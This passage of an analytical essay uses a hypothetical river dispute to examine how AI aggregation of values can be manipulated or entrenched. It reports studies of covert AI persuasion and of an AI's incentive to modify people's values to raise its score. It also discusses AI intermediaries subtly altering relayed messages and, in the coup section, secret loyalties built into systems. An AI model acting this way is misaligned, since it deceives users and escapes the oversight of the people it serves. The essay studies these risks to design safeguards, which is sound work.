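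Some researchers doubt that agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with the freedom that deliberation is supposed to express. A fisher who refuses to sign the statement may be the only person telling the others something they need to know.

People may not want to take part either. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) is meant to save people time by having AI representatives deliberate for them. This might produce a better agreement, but a Northerner who sends a representative never hears the fishers herself, so she has little reason to change her own λ.

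### Arguing people into caring

An AI could also try to persuade the Northerners directly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert and open persuasion on 3,160 American voters. Everyone first spent four weeks getting used to a custom chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

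Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

If a conversation about the canal worked as well, it would change about 13 of the 60 Northerners' votes, and the canal would lose by 53 to 47 instead of winning by 60 to 40. But people may hold their loyalties more firmly than their opinions about basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose partly because few Americans have settled views on it. They also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so it may have faded later.

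The weak result for covert persuasion offers limited reassurance, because basic income rarely came up and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. The river assistant's users would talk to it about water all the time. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The conversations shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

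Persuasion can also narrow concern. A Northern water company could use the same chatbot to persuade people that the South wastes its water. In the open conversations, supporters of basic income moved further against it (0.42) than opponents moved towards it (0.22). Support for basic income doesn't measure concern for outsiders, but the result gives no reason to think that arguments for generosity are naturally more persuasive.

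### When is it legitimate to change people's values?

The post on Harsanyi's theorem notes that an AI that adds up people's preferences could gain by modifying people, if it counts the preferences they have afterwards. If λ is 0.5, the assistant rejects the canal and scores 0. If it could persuade everyone to move to λ = 0, it could build the canal and score 400, and at λ = −0.5 it would score 1,600. With the reservoir, whose total is 16,400 + 9,600λ, it would gain by making people kinder. Designers could remove this incentive by counting only the preferences people had before the assistant tried to change them, but then persuasion couldn't save the lake.

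Correcting a factual mistake is the easiest kind of influence to defend. Telling Petra how much the canal would harm the South helps her get what she already wants. Olga, by contrast, already knows the facts and gives Southerners' interests a weight of 0.7, so changing her vote would mean changing how much she cares about them. Her vote would then partly reflect the assistant's values.

Yudkowsky's cautious rule for friends is to act on what someone would want only as far as they would readily agree if you explained it. If Fred hears the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky's own proposal goes further, because Fred might not readily accept that he hates Steve. Yudkowsky thought an AI needed different precautions than a friend does, but a river assistant that can't reliably predict what Olga would think after years of reflection has little justification for overruling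 her.

He also asks what advice he would give to programmers whose values he abhorred, then tries to follow it himself. Southerners who want an assistant to raise the Northerners' λ should therefore ask what rules they would want if Northerners were using it to lower theirs. They would probably want it to say openly that it was trying to persuade them, let the other side reply, and stop when asked. These rules allow a fisher to describe what pumping would do to her family but forbid eight weeks of hints. The rules may not be enough if the assistant argues much better than anyone who replies to it.

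Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed doesn't help much. A Northerner would probably say she now saw things more clearly whether the assistant had persuaded her to care about the South or to stop caring about it. It would be better to ask her beforehand what she would agree to. She might agree to hear from the fishers before voting, as a juror agrees to hear both sides, without agreeing to let the assistant keep talking until her λ reaches 0.75.

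## Could aggregation make one faction's advantage permanent?

The Southerners could recover from losing one vote. They would be much worse off if the North could use each win to make the next one easier, by changing who votes, exaggerating what it wants, or shaping the opinions that the river assistant collects next year. A few people might even seize the assistant and stop asking for opinions.

### Changing who counts

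If an AI follows a society's combined values, people have a reason to change what those values appear to be. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how people could do this when designers decide whose values count, measure those values and combine them.

Suppose the North requires voters to hold a registered land title, which ten of the Southerners lack. The canal would still harm all 40 Southerners, but only 30 could vote. If those 30 care fully about the other ten, and the assistant adds up all-things-considered preferences, it builds the canal whenever λ is below 0.4, compared with 1/6 before the change. A two-thirds rule wouldn't stop the canal, because 60 of 90 voters is exactly two-thirds.

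A faction can also bias the measurement, for instance by wording a survey question as "Should we let our water go to waste in a salty lake?" Whoever draws the voting districts has even more power. Suppose 60 Northerners and 40 Southerners are divided into five districts of 20 voters. The South wins no seats if every district has 8 Southerners, but it wins three if three districts have 11 Southerners each. A minority that controls the map can therefore entrench itself too.

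A designer can also get the result she wants more subtly. Baum points out that there are several ethically defensible ways to combine values, so a designer can work out which one favours her side and defend it on principle. She can choose majority rule if she wants the canal, or add up people's own benefits if she doesn't. Either way, she can say that the public decided, much as authoritarian governments do after sham elections.

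An AI told to follow the values of everyone now alive would also give more weight to a group that had killed its rivals. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if not for genocide, though imported diseases make it hard to say how much larger. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so a worldwide count today would probably give both less weight than it would have without the genocide.

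Baum's broad definition of manipulation includes things most people approve of, such as the campaign for women's suffrage and open argument about ethics. To separate these from the bad kinds, designers need a standard from outside the count. Even murder doesn't violate the principle that all living adults should count equally, because the dead have no standing. One of Baum's suggestions is an AI that mainly pursues people's welfare and follows their combined values only where doing so reduces welfare little. Such an AI would probably reject the canal, but its designers would have to justify the arrangement without appealing to a vote.

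### Exaggerating

Impartial groups lose influence when an assistant adds up preferences, so each side has a reason to seem more parochial than it is. Similarly, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that people who rate a chatbot's answers may gain by misreporting their preferences once they understand that training ranks answers roughly by the Borda rule.

Northerners rank the three answers about the smaller canal in the order shown below, while Southerners rank the compensated canal first and the uncompensated one last. The table shows how often each answer beats the other two, on average.

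| What raters report | Build it | Build it and compensate the South | Don't build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Northerners rank compensation last | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Southerners also rank "don't build it" first | 60% | 20% | 70% |

If everyone is honest, the compromise wins. The Northerners can get their favourite instead by pretending to hate the compromise, and only 21 of the 60 need to lie. But if the Southerners expect this and exaggerate too, nobody gets a canal, although everyone would have preferred the compromise.

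Most raters probably don't know the rule, and one rater among thousands usually has little influence. But *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone. Suppose only the Northern plan includes electric motors for the sluice gates, and nobody cares about the motors. A Northerner who claims to care enormously about them could change the decision. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model to help whoever is least satisfied, can also be manipulated.

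A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategy-proof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. The proof uses a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, which implies that such a rule must either always follow the same person or only ever choose between the same two options.

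The lottery that adopts a randomly picked voter's favourite plan can do just as badly. If each of 100 people has a favourite plan worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, the lottery never picks a compromise worth 0.99 to everybody. The total benefit is then 1 instead of 99.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is only approximately strategy-proof. It estimates what each rater values and takes the median, or middle, estimate. Under some extra assumptions, raters can gain little by lying, and the possible gain shrinks as each rater compares more answers.

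The median has a serious drawback in the basin. Suppose the Northerners want to send 20% of the water south and the Southerners want 60%. The average is 36%, or 40% if both sides exaggerate as much as they can. The median is 20% whatever the Southerners say. Nobody gains by lying, but the North gets exactly what it wants. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee that the method also does well for total welfare assumes the median is close to the average when there are many raters, which needn't be true of a population with two camps.

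*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to adjust each worker's influence over time according to the accuracy of their feedback. This makes sense for questions with a right answer. But if a platform judged accuracy by agreement with other workers, honest Southerners would look inaccurate and lose influence.

### Learning from people it has already influenced

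Even if everyone is honest, the assistant may be collecting opinions it helped create. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use "lock-in" to mean a state in which some set of ideas becomes dominant and stays that way while the alternatives fade. They suspect that chatbots encourage this by learning what people think and repeating it back to them.

In the mathematical model, one AI and many people try to estimate something, such as how much water the lake needs. Everyone takes their own measurements. The AI pools people's beliefs and announces the result, which people treat as new evidence even though it includes their own earlier beliefs. This makes them more confident, and the AI learns from that confidence when it next pools their beliefs, so the same evidence is counted again.

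Whether people find the truth depends on the number of people multiplied by how much the AI trusts each person and how much each person trusts the AI. (Trust of 1 means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own.) Everybody eventually finds the truth if the product is below 1, but they settle permanently on a wrong answer if it is above 1. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 once trust is above 0.1 in both directions. But people may trust a summary of millions of opinions less than a chat with five friends, so the product can stay below 1 even in a large population.

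This model is about facts rather than values, and the mistake need not favour the larger group. The model still matters here, because impartial voters such as Petra will support the canal if they all underestimate the harm to the South.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents with different opinions repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that had read all their views. On each of four topics, the agents ended up close to one extreme. They had instructions about how much to trust the authority, so this is weak evidence about people.

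Qiu and colleagues also analysed a year of conversations from 167,062 real users of a site offering free access to ChatGPT, measuring how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in their messages were. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. But over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, though only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure what caused the drops. People may also mention fewer topics to a chatbot without holding fewer opinions.

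Repeatedly retraining a chatbot on people's views can enlarge a majority if training exaggerates the majority's lead. Suppose 60% of townspeople think the fishing families have no claim to the lake. Each year the developer retrains a chatbot on the townspeople's current views, and a tenth of them adopt whichever view the chatbot gives them. Under the formula in Halpern and colleagues, an optimisation strength of 1 makes the chatbot express each view as often as people hold it, so the split stays at 60–40. At a strength of 2, the majority grows to 72% after ten years, and at 10 it grows to 86%.

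These figures depend heavily on how persuasive the chatbot is. If 1% of people adopt its view each year, the majority reaches only 64%, even at a strength of 10. The experiment on basic income found almost no effect from eight weeks of covert persuasion and a large effect from a single open conversation, so either assumption could be realistic.

The AI might also relay people's messages to each other and alter them along the way. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) combines theory with data from real social networks, and finds that the bias an intermediary introduces can grow as people exchange views. An assistant that made every Southern complaint sound slightly milder could gradually convince the North that nobody minds the canal. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025), AI agents discussed a film, and a slight early lead for one opinion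 grew until the other disappeared. Under different conditions, though, neither side gained a lasting lead.

### Taking control of the system

A faction that controls the assistant outright doesn't need to outnumber the others. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. They think the most likely perpetrators are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. The AI they have in mind would outperform top human experts at things like planning, weapons development and hacking.

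Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, lists three sources of danger. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others rely on. Or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. In the basin, a secret loyalty would be the hardest of these to notice, because the assistant might divide the water fairly for years and then obey one engineer at a critical moment.

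At present even dictators need other people. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and any of them may refuse orders. Suppose cutting off the South requires 20 gatekeepers, each with a 10% chance of refusing the order. If they decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will refuse. If 20 copies of one AI system replaced them, the copies would probably all make the same choice, so the chance of a refusal could drop to 10%. Developers could make the system more likely to refuse than a person is, but whoever can retrain it can also remove that tendency.

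The same uniformity matters even when nobody is planning a coup. A majority ordinarily acts through thousands of officials, and a few of them will bend an unfair rule or apply it badly. An AI can apply the rule the same way every time. Officials also retire, and their successors may see things differently, but a developer can keep a model or its training data for as long as it likes.

### Would elections, competition and retraining undo it?

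Developers replace their models far more often than most countries replace their judges. Voters remove governments, and users can switch to another chatbot. Someone who worries about lock-in has to explain why none of this would be enough to prevent it.

Elections help if the losers have a realistic chance of winning later. They would help a Northern town that lost a quarrel with its neighbour, because it could ally with the South next time. They help the Southerners less if the two Northern towns always vote together. An election can change who gives the assistant its orders only if the assistant obeys the winner.

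Retraining keeps an assistant in line with current opinion, but how often developers retrain it makes no difference if λ in the towns stays at 0. If earlier versions have shifted opinion, retraining will pass that shift on to the next version.

Competition is the most promising of the three, and there is some evidence on how it might work. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an American experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. About 71% of participants went back to a model they had preferred earlier.

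Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with 90% Democratic raters for one copy and 90% Republican raters for the other. They tested both copies on 160 new survey questions on which the parties disagree. The copies gave different answers to 41% of the questions in one family of models, 21% in another and 12% in a third. In every run, the differences were on average in the expected political direction, and in one family they clearly extended to subjects left out of the training.

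The 90–10 split was deliberately extreme, and some of the divergence may be random variation in training. With gentler training, two of the families diverged on only 3% to 4% of questions. Törnberg and colleagues also simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models that learned from their own users. The models drifted further apart only if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. The available data don't show whether real markets meet those conditions.

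Competition may give each faction its own chatbot, which would prevent one faction from controlling them all. That is better for the Southerners than a single Northern chatbot, but it wouldn't make either side care more about the other. Developers could avoid the split by pooling feedback from everyone. In a small test, moving from separate to fully pooled feedback cut the share of differing answers from 32% to 4%. But 60% of the pooled feedback in the basin would come from Northerners, and Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that pooling shifts the question to whose preferences should set the common target.

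A single developer could also offer varied answers. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train several models on different patterns of preference, then show users a range of answers or pick one of the models at random. This works for a question about politics, where different people can receive different answers. But the river has only one set of gates, so someone still has to choose which model controls them.

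### Is impartiality one side's values?

Some people will say that an impartiality constraint is itself a way for one faction to win permanently. Some evidence supports this, since universalists tend to hold left-wing views in rich Western countries, though much less so elsewhere. Cappelen and colleagues open their survey by quoting Peter Singer, who welcomes wider moral concern, and Theresa May, who as Britain's prime minister told self-described citizens of the world that they were citizens "of nowhere". If a developer trained its models to give foreigners the same weight as citizens, the models would tend to support one side in arguments about immigration and foreign aid, and no election could reverse this.

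Universalism is only loosely connected to left-wing views. Across all 60 countries, people who split money equally agreed with left-wing policies more than people who gave strangers nothing, but only by 0.06 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale. This difference is larger than the one between the richest and poorest fifths of a country, but it is small enough that many universalists could still be conservative.

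Which strangers the constraint covers also matters. Cappelen and colleagues found that people who treated their compatriots equally were more likely to want less economic inequality. Treating foreigners equally was unrelated to this view, but it was associated with helping the poor abroad and with less enthusiasm for a strong military. A rule that counts Northerners and Southerners equally therefore favors one side in fewer political disputes than a rule that counts everyone on earth equally.

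A constraint can also protect people while staying neutral about most policies. The rule "Nobody loses their vote because of where they live" leaves loyal Northerners free to campaign for spending Northern money on Northerners. A rule requiring the assistant to maximise the welfare of everyone on the river would settle most of those arguments in advance. The loyalists have a much better complaint against this second rule, because it would treat their view of what people owe their neighbours as an error, and they could never vote to restore that view.

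The usual reply to the charge is that equal treatment protects every group, since any of them may be in the minority one day. Whether this should persuade a selfish Northerner depends on the odds. Suppose there is a probability p that the two groups will have traded places by the time a project like the canal comes up. Without a constraint, she gains 1 if the North is still on top and loses 2 if it isn't, for an average of

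(1 − p) × 1 − p × 2 = 1 − 3p

She is better off with the constraint if p is above one-third. If she would lose 9 instead of 2, a 10% chance of losing makes her indifferent.

The Northerners, though, are always upstream. If they also expect AI to keep them in power, p is lower still, so they have less reason to accept the constraint just when the South needs it most. The argument works better if the North might split. With two Northern towns of 30 and a South of 40, any two can outvote the third. A Northerner who helps to abolish protection for minorities could then end up in the minority herself.

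The reply doesn't help the fishing families, because the voters can be confident that they won't become fishers. The case for protecting the lake therefore has to be based on what the families are owed.

### Comparing the safeguards

No single safeguard covers every route to a permanent advantage.

| Safeguard | Where it helps | How a faction could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting everyone's values again at regular intervals | Opinions change, or people learn more | Influence the opinions or remove voters before the next count |
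| Expiry dates for rules | A temporary majority passes a rule to benefit itself | Make sure that what happens on expiry is just as favourable |
| A veto for each group | The majority tries to take something new | Secure the advantage before the veto exists, then veto its removal |
| Several competing systems | One developer or official might control everything | Win control of the one system that runs the gates |
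| Public rules | Designers might quietly favour their own side | Study the rules and misreport |

Some of these work much better together. A veto alone would protect a canal that already existed. If permission to use the canal expired every five years and renewal needed both groups' consent, the North would have to keep the South willing to renew. But a few Southerners could then demand almost everything the canal is worth to the North, so the renewal terms might need to limit what either side can ask for.

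Expiry dates are less suitable for basic protections. If the fishers' standing lapsed every five years, the towns could exclude them by not renewing it. Designers could make standing and a minimum water level harder to change than everything else, as many constitutions do with basic rights. This entrenches a value judgement too, so the list of such protections should be short.

Using several AI suppliers protects better against a coup than against an ordinary majority. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, and that AI projects give several parties access to their best systems and check those systems for secret loyalties. In the basin, two assistants from different companies could each have to approve any large change to the gates, so an engineer would need to corrupt both. But if the towns told both assistants to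 follow the majority, both would approve the canal.

Publishing the rules would show 21 Northerners how to defeat the compromise on compensation, but secrecy is probably worse, because the assistant's designers would know the rules anyway, and some of them may be Northerners. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a change. Törnberg and colleagues point out that developers disclose little about how they use feedback, and that people mostly talk to chatbots in private, so a model could drift towards one side without its users or even its developer realising. The towns could guard against this by having someone outside the basin regularly test the assistant on the same set of disputes, with North and South swapped in half of them, and publish the results.
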